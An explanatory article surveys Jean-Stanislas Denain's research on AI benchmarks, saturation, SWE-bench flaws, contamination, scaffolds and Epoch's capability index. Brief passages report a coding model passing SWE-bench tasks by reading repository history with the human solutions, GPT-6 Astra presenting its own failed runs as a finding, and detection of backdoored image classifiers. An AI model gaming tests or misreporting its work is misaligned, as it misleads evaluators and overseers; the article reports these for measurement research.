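# Jean-Stanislas Denain on AI benchmarks and the measurement of AI progress

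## Denain's work and the problem of saturated benchmarks

Jean-Stanislas Denain studies how to measure what artificial intelligence systems can do and how fast they are improving. He is a senior researcher at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and his staff profile lists him as leader of its Insights team. As a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, he worked mainly on the interpretability of neural networks (working out what goes on inside them) and their robustness (whether they still behave well on unfamiliar inputs). He was still a Berkeley student in June 2025, when he and Brand reviewed a well-known coding test for Epoch in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025).

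Most of Denain's work is co-authored, including nine of the ten pieces on his Epoch profile from February to July 2026. Their subjects range as far as robot factories and the job advertisements of Chinese AI companies. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, a podcast interview, Lambert (2026) introduced him as someone with whom he increasingly debates "the state and trajectory of AI". This section covers his papers on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, starting with his work at Berkeley on a different kind of test.

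### Testing the instruments

Researchers had built various methods for looking inside neural networks, but it was unclear which to trust. Two of Denain's Berkeley papers, both with Jacob Steinhardt, test such methods by checking whether they detect known differences between networks.

The earlier paper, *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021), tests formulas for measuring how similar two neural network layers' representations are. A layer's representation of an input is the list of numbers it turns that input into. The formulas often disagree, and the paper proposes that a good one should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and unaffected by changes that don't. Two popular formulas each failed half of this test. One, centered kernel alignment, barely changed when the researchers removed information from the last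 layer of a language model called BERT. They had to delete 97% of the layer's principal components (the main directions in which its numbers vary) before the formula gave a larger distance than it gives for two BERTs with different random starting points. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier reading that layer had dropped from 80% to 63%, on a task where guessing gets 50%. The other, a version of canonical correlation analysis, was too sensitive to random starting points. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two such BERTs than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. An older and mostly neglected formula, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, did consistently well. *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark of similarity measures, lists the paper among earlier attempts to check such measures against what models predict.

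Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, then gave similar treatment to five methods that produce pictures of how an image classifier processes an image. They assembled 24 networks with known abnormalities and asked whether each method's pictures stood out from those of 12 normal networks. If the abnormality was severe enough to lower the network's ordinary accuracy, the methods nearly always caught it. Subtler faults mostly slipped through. No method flagged the networks whose training data lacked every image of one class, such as backpacks, even though those networks could no longer recognise that class at all. For backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network misclassify an image, the choice of method mattered a great deal: one caught all six of the tampered networks and another caught one. (Denain also co-wrote the 2023 paper "Overthinking the Truth", on language models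 that copy false examples from their prompts.)

### How a benchmark runs out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or almost anything else that someone can mark, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

A percentage has a floor and a ceiling, and this causes most of the trouble. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, point out that a really bad model scores 0% and so does an extremely bad one, while at the top a really good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. Take a test of 100 undergraduate physics problems. A model that can barely add will get about zero, and so will a model that has mastered school algebra but knows no physics, although the second is far more capable. A model at the level of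 a good physics graduate and one at the level of a leading physicist will both get nearly everything right. Only for models that can solve some of the problems and not others does a gain in ability show up as a gain in score. (With four-option multiple choice the floor is about 25%, since that is what guessing earns, but the logic is the same.)

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. On a podcast from Epoch AI, Denain's colleague Anson Ho said that most benchmarks now last months, and the really good ones a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, said that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from the end of 2023, was saturated by the winter of 2025, and he thought two years was impressive. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the whole recipe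 behind such tests obsolete. They consist of text-only questions that are easy to grade and take human experts a few hours at most.

Burnham argued that saturation is less of a problem than people think, because even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release shows something that AI can do. That seems right for finding out whether models can handle a given kind of task. But such a benchmark is much less useful for finding out whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, which requires comparing models from different years. As Ho and colleagues note, models improve so fast that they spend very little time in the middle of any one test's score range, so no single test covers a long enough period to show the trend.

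### From 8% to 74%

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), for example, was designed as a response to saturation. By then, leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, a broad and popular test of academic knowledge. The new exam has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics or people with graduate degrees. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports.

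The organizers tested each question on several leading models before sending it to human reviewers, and rejected it if the models got it right. From more than 70,000 logged attempts, they kept about 13,000 questions that the models had answered incorrectly, and expert review cut these down to the final set. OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full exam, at 8.0%. Two other models that could not read images took only the text questions and scored higher, the best at 13.4%.

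The first scores were low partly because the organizers had removed questions that models could answer. The paper acknowledges this and warns against reading much into small changes near zero, since models sometimes guess correctly. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and Grok 2 scored 3.0%, a difference of seven or eight questions out of 2,500, which is too small to rank one model above the other.

Less than two years later, scores are much higher. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the results table on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the model's score on the exam as 74.2%. Other recent models in the table range from 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 67.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. For now, the exam is useful for comparing leading models because their scores, which were once clustered near the bottom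 of the scale, span 17 points.

The 8% and the 74.2% are not fully comparable, though, because Fable 5.2 took the exam with tools, which in Anthropic's tests of this kind have meant searching the web and running code. The models of early 2025 were given a standard prompt that asked for their reasoning and then an answer. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that reproduces results from one of Anthropic's model cards, lists an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. If tools helped Fable 5.2 by a similar amount, it would score somewhere in the mid-sixties without them, and most of the rise since 2025 would remain, but that is a guess from one other model. A model with web access might also find the answers online, because the questions are public. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another model read the transcripts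 for signs of copying, and marked the confirmed cases wrong.

### Scaffolds and the price of an improvement

Tools are one part of a scaffold, the software that prompts a model, gives it tools and runs it in a loop. A language model on its own takes in one piece of text and produces another, which works well for a quiz question but poorly for a job that involves trial and error or keeping notes. A scaffold can run the model's code, return the error message and prompt the model to try again. The same model may then score much higher, which makes it hard to tell how much of the score is due to the model.

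Before he joined Epoch, Denain worked on this with Davidson, Pablo Villalobos and Guillem Bas. Their 2023 paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques that improve a model after its main training is over. It sorted them into five categories: scaffolds, tools, prompting methods, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning (a short extra round of training). The techniques were hard to compare because their results came from different benchmarks, and there is no obvious way to tell whether ten points on a mathematics test are worth more than ten points on a general knowledge test.

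Their answer was to convert everything into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. More training compute makes models better across a wide range of tasks, in a fairly regular way, so it can serve as a common currency. The conversion starts with a model trained with compute *C*. Add the technique and measure the new performance. Then estimate *C′*, the training compute that a plain model, without the technique, would need to perform equally well. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio

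*C′* / *C*

and a gain of 5 means that the technique improved the score by as much as five times the training compute would have done.

One of their cases is a scaffold called LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), which has the model propose several solutions to a programming problem, test them, reflect on what went wrong and continue from the most promising attempts. On a programming benchmark called HumanEval, the older GPT-3.5 inside this scaffold beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much compute to train. Since GPT-3.5 with the scaffold beat GPT-4, the scaffold's gain on this benchmark was more than 10. The scaffold used extra compute to run the model instead of to train it. It could sample five candidates at each of eight steps and call the model twice for each candidate, for a total of 80 calls where a plain prompt needs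 one.

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. These numbers are rough because Davidson and colleagues relied on results from other papers and ran no experiments, and because the training compute of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is an outside estimate. They say they don't have high confidence in any single figure but consider the figures informative in aggregate.

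The gain also depends heavily on the benchmark. Toolformer, a small model with access to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, had a gain above 20 on factual and mathematical questions but showed no significant improvement at translation, even though its tools included a translation system. For another model, which was fine-tuned on scientific papers and took a majority vote over many attempts, a simple fit gave a gain of 1,200,000 on a mathematics benchmark. Davidson and colleagues thought some of the estimates were implausibly high. This is partly because of how the gain is measured. If extra training compute barely raises the score on a test, even a modest improvement is equated with a huge increase in compute. This would happen, for example, near the saturated end of a benchmark.

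Still, the idea has been useful for adding up different sources of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites the paper in estimating that larger training runs and better training algorithms together increase effective compute more than tenfold a year, and that improvements made after training raise the yearly increase to more than thirtyfold.

### Measures that outlast a single test

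Reasoning models have since become another source of progress. They are trained, largely by reinforcement learning (which rewards successful answers), to write out intermediate steps before they answer. On the Epoch podcast, Burnham recalled that some mathematics benchmarks were saturated almost as soon as such models appeared. A real jump in ability can saturate the test meant to measure it, which makes the trend harder to track.

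Two prominent measures are designed to avoid the ceiling on benchmark scores. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. Unlike a percentage, a time horizon has no maximum, though measuring longer ones requires longer tasks. Epoch uses many benchmarks to estimate a single capability score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174.

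Denain's benchmark work at Epoch addresses two questions. The first is which skills a score on a particular test reflects, and how much of the score is due to the scaffold or to tasks the model has seen before. His review of SWE-bench Verified with Brand addresses this question. The second is how to track progress once tests saturate, which led him and his colleagues to combine many benchmarks into one scale and then to ask whether progress has sped up.

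## What a single benchmark score measures

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks. Each comes from one of twelve Python projects on GitHub, a site that hosts open-source code. Users there report a bug by opening an "issue", and a programmer may answer with a proposed change called a pull request. The project's maintainers then merge the change into the code or reject it. Every task is based on a pull request that was merged. After OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, AI companies routinely reported scores on it when they launched a model.

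The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the human fix (the "gold patch") or the tests used for scoring. It has to find the right place in a large codebase and write a patch. The evaluator applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set contains tests that fail on the original code because of the bug and should now pass, and the second contains tests that passed before and should still pass, to check that the patch has not broken anything nearby. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

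Brand and Denain considered this much more realistic than earlier coding benchmarks, which mostly set short puzzles to solve from scratch. But the tasks are small. The people who checked the benchmark's tasks estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who knew the project:

| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed in the human fix |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
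| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | – |

The estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers fix four of the tasks in the shortest group, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The sample is tiny, though, and the engineers may not have known the projects.

The tasks are small largely because of how the benchmark's makers chose them. They kept only merged pull requests that also changed the project's tests, which favours isolated bugs. Human reviewers then rejected over two-thirds of the tasks they looked at, many because the description was unclear. This was necessary for fair marking, but much of a programmer's job is working out what a vague request means. An Amazon analysis that Brand and Denain cite classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes and only 9% as requests for new features.

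Some issues suggest a solution. Other researchers called this a leak that makes the benchmark unrealistic. Brand and Denain disagree, because real bug reports often suggest a fix and many projects ask for one. That is a fair defence of the benchmark's realism, though the hints still make those tasks easier.

The range of projects is also narrow. Nearly half the tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites, and the five largest projects supply more than 80%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

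### How many tasks are broken

A task is unfair if, for example, the tests check for something that the issue never mentions. To estimate how common this is, Brand and Denain took the five best submissions on the benchmark's public leaderboard and found 85 tasks that none of them had solved. They examined 40 of these by hand and judged 14 invalid, or 35%. If the same rate holds for all 85, about 30 tasks are invalid, which is 6% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Some tasks that only one or two of the five submissions solved may also be invalid, and applying the 35% rate to them too brings the total to 10%. Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks are invalid, and described their standard as deliberately strict. For example, they rejected one task because its issue mentioned a failure with negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes.

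OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit that found more flaws. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of those tasks (59.4%), which is about 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any flaws in the 362 tasks outside the audit.

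The most common fault was a test that required a specific implementation. In one Pylint task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct patch fails if it calls the function anything else. Other tests covered work that was missing from the task description. One human fix for the mathematics library SymPy addressed three issues, and the tests checked all three, but the model received the description of only one.

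Chance can't easily explain the gap between the two estimates. With a sample of 40, a rate of 35% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, which puts the upper end at about 50%, still below 59%. OpenAI's pool of tasks was also larger than the 85 that Brand and Denain sampled from, and probably easier on average, so it would be expected to have a lower rate of flaws. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's reviewers, with six or more people on each task, noticed problems that two researchers missed, or that they used a different standard for what counts as a flaw.

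The difference matters most when scores are high. In the six months before OpenAI's audit, the best score on the benchmark rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. If 10% of the tasks are impossible, the ceiling is 90% and there was still room to improve. If 16% are impossible, the ceiling is about 84% and the benchmark was nearly saturated. These ceilings assume that models fail the impossible tasks, but OpenAI found that they sometimes pass them.

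### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. Brand and Denain rated the risk as high in 2025, mainly by inference. The projects are popular and public, the set of issues has not changed since October 2023, and anyone can download collections of GitHub issues and pull requests to train on. Brand and Denain thought it safe to assume that current and future models had seen both the code and the issues.

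OpenAI then found direct evidence of memorization. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1, which is correct. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other models, over 15 turns per task, to find out what they remembered. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced details of the issue and the exact fix.

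These examples are hand-picked, and OpenAI gave no figure for how many tasks each model remembered. They show that contamination exists but not how many points it adds to a score. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other companies to use SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

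OpenAI withdrew that advice less than five months later, in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the best model must have passed broken tasks that made up at least about a tenth of the benchmark. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

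### When a passing patch is not good enough

Lax tests are also a problem for SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain had warned that a patch might pass the tests and still introduce new bugs, which would make scores too high. In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers, from three of the benchmark's twelve projects, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and decided whether they would merge them. The maintainers did not know whether a human or a model had written each patch.

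Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR counted that rate as a full score, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic scores, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

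Some of these rejections were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the patch broke other code or did not fix the problem. METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after review. Better prompts might also fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

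METR also had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This is in some tension with OpenAI's finding that many tests are too strict. But the check was small, and maintainers who reject a third of the human fixes will also reject some AI patches that work.

In 2025 Brand and Denain wrote that saturation of the benchmark would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects without help. They did not think it would show that models can design systems, build new features or work equally well in unfamiliar private code. The later findings weaken even the claim about fixing issues. A high score shows that a model can produce patches that pass the tests in projects it probably remembers, but a maintainer might still reject half of them.

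Epoch AI's page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed". The label comes from Benchmark Reviews, an auditing project that Epoch announced in *The Epoch Brief* of October 8, 2026. The page still gives the old error estimate of 5% to 10%, which looks too low after OpenAI's audit.

### The same model under different conditions

The same model can get different scores on a benchmark, even one without bad tasks, depending on how the evaluator runs it. One reason is the scaffold, and Brand and Denain collected several examples from SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold, and GPT-4o went from 23% to 33.2% when its scaffold changed. A version of DeepSeek's R1 model scored 33% with Epoch's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Some models could not call Epoch's tools properly, and they failed the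 task each time this happened.

The scaffold can easily reverse the order of two models that are close together, but it is unlikely to hide a large difference in ability. In Brand and Denain's figures, GPT-4o with the better of its two scaffolds was still 29 points behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its worse one. This suggests that their conclusion that the scaffold matters as much as the model is too strong.

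In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI reported similar effects in newer models. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. (The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives both as percentage points.) An evaluator can compare models by using one simple scaffold for all of them, but finding out the best that AI can do requires using each company's own product, which makes the models harder to compare. Epoch upgraded its scaffold, environment and token limits in February 2026, and scores improved significantly. Its default chart now leaves out the older results because the upgrade would otherwise look like a sudden advance in AI.

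A score also depends on the test environment, because a poorly designed one lets models cheat. The Decoder describes a coding model, IQuest-Coder, that beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench by reading the project's later history, which contained the human solutions. Epoch deletes that history and cuts off network access.

For open models, which many companies host, the choice of host can matter more than any of this. Epoch ran GLM-4.6, another Chinese model, through 15 providers on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question version of the GPQA science test. The Decoder reports that scores ranged from around 80% to below 40%. Some providers cut answers short or returned nothing, and others refused requests because they had received too many. Epoch retried failed requests up to three times before marking the question wrong, so the lowest scores mostly reflect bad service. Epoch normally resolves such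 errors before publishing a score on its regular leaderboard.

Formatting can have a similar effect. Epoch AI has recorded scores of 13% to 15% on GPQA Diamond for some older models, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because answers that weren't in the required format got no credit.

Then there is chance. Epoch tested gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and different settings for the randomness of its answers. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which might look like evidence that some prompts are better than others. But a score *p* on *n* questions has a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, of

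√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.77 and *n* = 198, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 0.03. A model that would get 77% of all such questions right will score between 74% and 80% on about two-thirds of random sets of 198 questions. The full spread in Epoch's test spans one standard error either side of the middle.

The formula does not quite suit comparisons between prompts, because every prompt was tested on the same 198 questions and none had an easier set. Epoch's more direct evidence is that scores varied over a similar range when it repeated the test without changing anything. It therefore runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and averages the scores. Averaging reduces the noise from the model's own randomness, but only more questions can reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few. Halving that uncertainty would take about 800 questions in total.

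### The work that benchmarks leave out

Even a precise score on a sound benchmark covers only tasks that can be graded automatically. This makes it especially hard to answer one of the biggest questions in AI forecasting, how close AI is to doing AI research itself. Many experts think that fully automating this research would greatly speed up progress. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Denain, Kwon and Ho, 2026) argues that forecasters have relied on whatever is easy to measure, such as computing power or performance on self-contained tasks. A researcher at a leading company may have to coordinate five projects at once with no clear test of success, which no benchmark measures.

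They propose starting with a list of the tasks that make up the work. Economists who study automation already use a database called O\*NET, which lists the tasks in about 1,000 jobs across the whole US economy, but its descriptions are too broad for this purpose. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe nearly anything they do.

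The new list has over sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the stages of a research project. One category, "Run", covers operating training runs and finished systems. Its tasks include keeping large computer clusters healthy, keeping the service to customers stable, and monitoring training runs, which means noticing when something goes wrong and getting the run back on course. Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task in two whenever they thought AI might take over its parts at very different times.

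They then rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a human directs most of the work. At 4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a human supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. With regular updates, the list could show what share of the work AI has taken over and which parts of the job a new benchmark result is relevant to.

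Denain, Kwon and Ho call the ratings "quite subjective" and hope others will find better ways to make them, for instance with companies' internal tests. They also point out that the list describes how humans do research now. An AI system might never need to write a memo summarising its results, or might make progress by a route that looks nothing like current research. Turning the ratings into a trend is also difficult because a count of automated tasks gives each one equal weight, but a single task that AI can't do might hold up all the others. Denain and his co-authors accept that forecasters would need to know which tasks are essential.

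Epoch has since tested AI on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI, but at 65% a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision.

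The models did better on well-defined jobs like coding and data analysis than on those that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It didn't notice its mistake and presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The same kind of error makes a badly hosted model look less capable than it is.

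In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI can do makes the remaining results look worse, much as filtering questions did for Humanity's Last Exam.

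## Joining benchmarks into one scale and testing for acceleration

No single benchmark covers enough years to show a trend, so Ho and colleagues joined 38 of them into one scale. Google DeepMind funded the project, and two of its researchers co-wrote the paper. The method relies on models that were tested on both an old benchmark and a newer one. Their scores show how much harder the newer benchmark is, so a model tested only on the old one can be compared with a model tested only on the new one.

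### How the scale works

Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on one number for the model and two for the benchmark:

*score* = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise around that point. It is steep if the tasks are all about equally hard, because a model that can do one can do nearly all of them, and shallow if the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks.

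The paper puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score σ(3 × −0.40), or about 23%, and GPT-5 would score σ(3 × 0.65), or about 88%. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 0, both would score above 99%. This second benchmark is saturated, so it barely shows the 1.05-unit gap in capability between the models.

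Researchers know only the scores and have to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models, about a fifth of all the possible pairings of model and benchmark, and they left out any model with fewer than four scores. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. This takes a few seconds. The program doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

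The scores don't fully determine the scale, though. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each *C* − *D* unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. They also stay the same if all the capabilities and difficulties double and all the slopes halve. The researchers therefore needed an anchor, and chose WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

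The equation comes from item response theory, which allows examiners to compare students who sat different exams. The theory normally uses the answer to each question, but Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores because question-level results are often unavailable. As a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. The method also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have done well on them yet.

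### One number for many skills

Ho and colleagues agree that capability is not one number, and their results show where treating it as one fails. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than their equation predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Burnham analysed nearly the same data in 2025 and found that two components explained most of the variation in scores. The first was close to general capability. He called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

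Even so, the single number predicts most scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the average R² (the share of variation in scores that the predictions explain) was 0.81.

A single number seems a reasonable way to compare language models with each other but a poor way to compare them with humans. Most people do nearly perfectly on some abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single ranking fits both. A later extension of the index uses four skill axes instead of one. But the available scores were too sparse to produce a stable answer, so its makers had to add assumptions, such as that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last.

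### Half a unit a year

Among models that set a record on release, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval: 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or about 13 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies the same approach with different units. When the researchers repeated the fit 100 times with random sets of benchmarks removed, the median was 0.54 units a year, so the result does not depend on a few tests.

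They also checked whether AI companies were inflating the trend by preparing for the benchmarks they advertise. Models looked slightly more capable on benchmarks that companies had reported than on those they hadn't, by 0.12 units (roughly a fifth of a year's progress). A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The scale can also show how fast training methods are improving. Ho and colleagues first looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the models share a training recipe and differ in training compute, so the differences between them show how much capability compute alone adds. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Subtracting this effect from the leading models left a gain of 0.297 units a year, which the researchers attributed to better methods. The equivalent saving in compute is

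*e*^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The range is very wide, from no saving at all to fiftyfold, mainly because the families disagree. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and the researchers don't know why.

### What a unit means

To give the units some meaning, Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest, where it had an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data.

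The line relates capability to the logarithm of the time horizon. Each 0.19-unit gain in capability doubles the horizon, so a steady gain of 0.55 units a year doubles it about every four months. Linear growth in capability therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that neither shape shows how fast AI is really improving, because the assumed curve sets the size of a unit. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two, but a different curve would give different distances. Ho and colleagues had tried another curve, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about equally well. The essay accepts that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture.

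Time horizons have a natural unit, but treating them as a direct measure of capability leads to strange results. The essay cites horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. On that measure, the 426-minute gain from one update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

The objection rules out claims that one model is "twice as capable" as another, but it does not much affect the order of the models. Whether progress has sped up is harder to judge, because the answer depends on whether a unit on the scale stays the same size from year to year.

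### A detector with many false alarms

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how soon anyone could detect a speedup in AI progress, such as one caused by automated AI research. They invented models whose rate of improvement doubled on a known date, gave each one scores on a quarter of the benchmarks, and fitted the scale to those scores. Their detector then drew two joined straight lines through the record-setting models and compared the slopes. With moderate noise, and when all the models sped up, it detected the doubling within two to three months.

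The detector also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the detector caught every one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

On the real data, the detector put a break in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a 1.95-fold speed-up just below the twofold threshold for an alarm. Epoch AI later ran a similar analysis of the ECI with data up to December 2025. It also put the break in April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 to 15 points a year, and gave a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up. The two analyses share most of their data, so the second adds little independent evidence.

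### Four measures and eight curves

Denain and Alexander Barry ran a stricter test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). They used four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices they built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. They fitted eight curves to each measure. Three consist of straight lines: a single line, two joined lines, and separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. The other five bend upwards, ranging from a gentle logarithmic curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

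A flexible curve can nearly always match past data better than a straight line, even when it is useless for prediction. So Denain and Barry fitted each curve to models released up to a certain date and measured its prediction errors for the six months after that date, then added the next model and repeated this. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because frequent small releases can make progress look faster than it is, and their main conclusions held in all four.

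On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. But on each measure, some of the upward-bending curves also predicted well. The results therefore leave unclear whether progress sped up once and then held steady, as the two straight lines imply, or is still speeding up, as an exponential or hyperbolic curve implies.

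WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and have no outside tools. Denain and Barry suggest that companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. Denain and Barry also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change in the trend.

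Their main caveat is that the three measures that show a speed-up mostly cover mathematics and programming. Companies have deliberately worked on both, and both are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly argued in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026 that benchmark gains had become a poorer guide to untested skills since reasoning models arrived.

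### The trend in late 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the estimate with newer models. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 points a year among other models.

These figures help explain why the earlier analyses put the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Those analyses fitted two lines that had to meet. If scores jump and then rise more steeply, joined lines can fit the pattern only by bending before the jump. Epoch's line for reasoning models, extended backwards, crosses its other line in February 2024.

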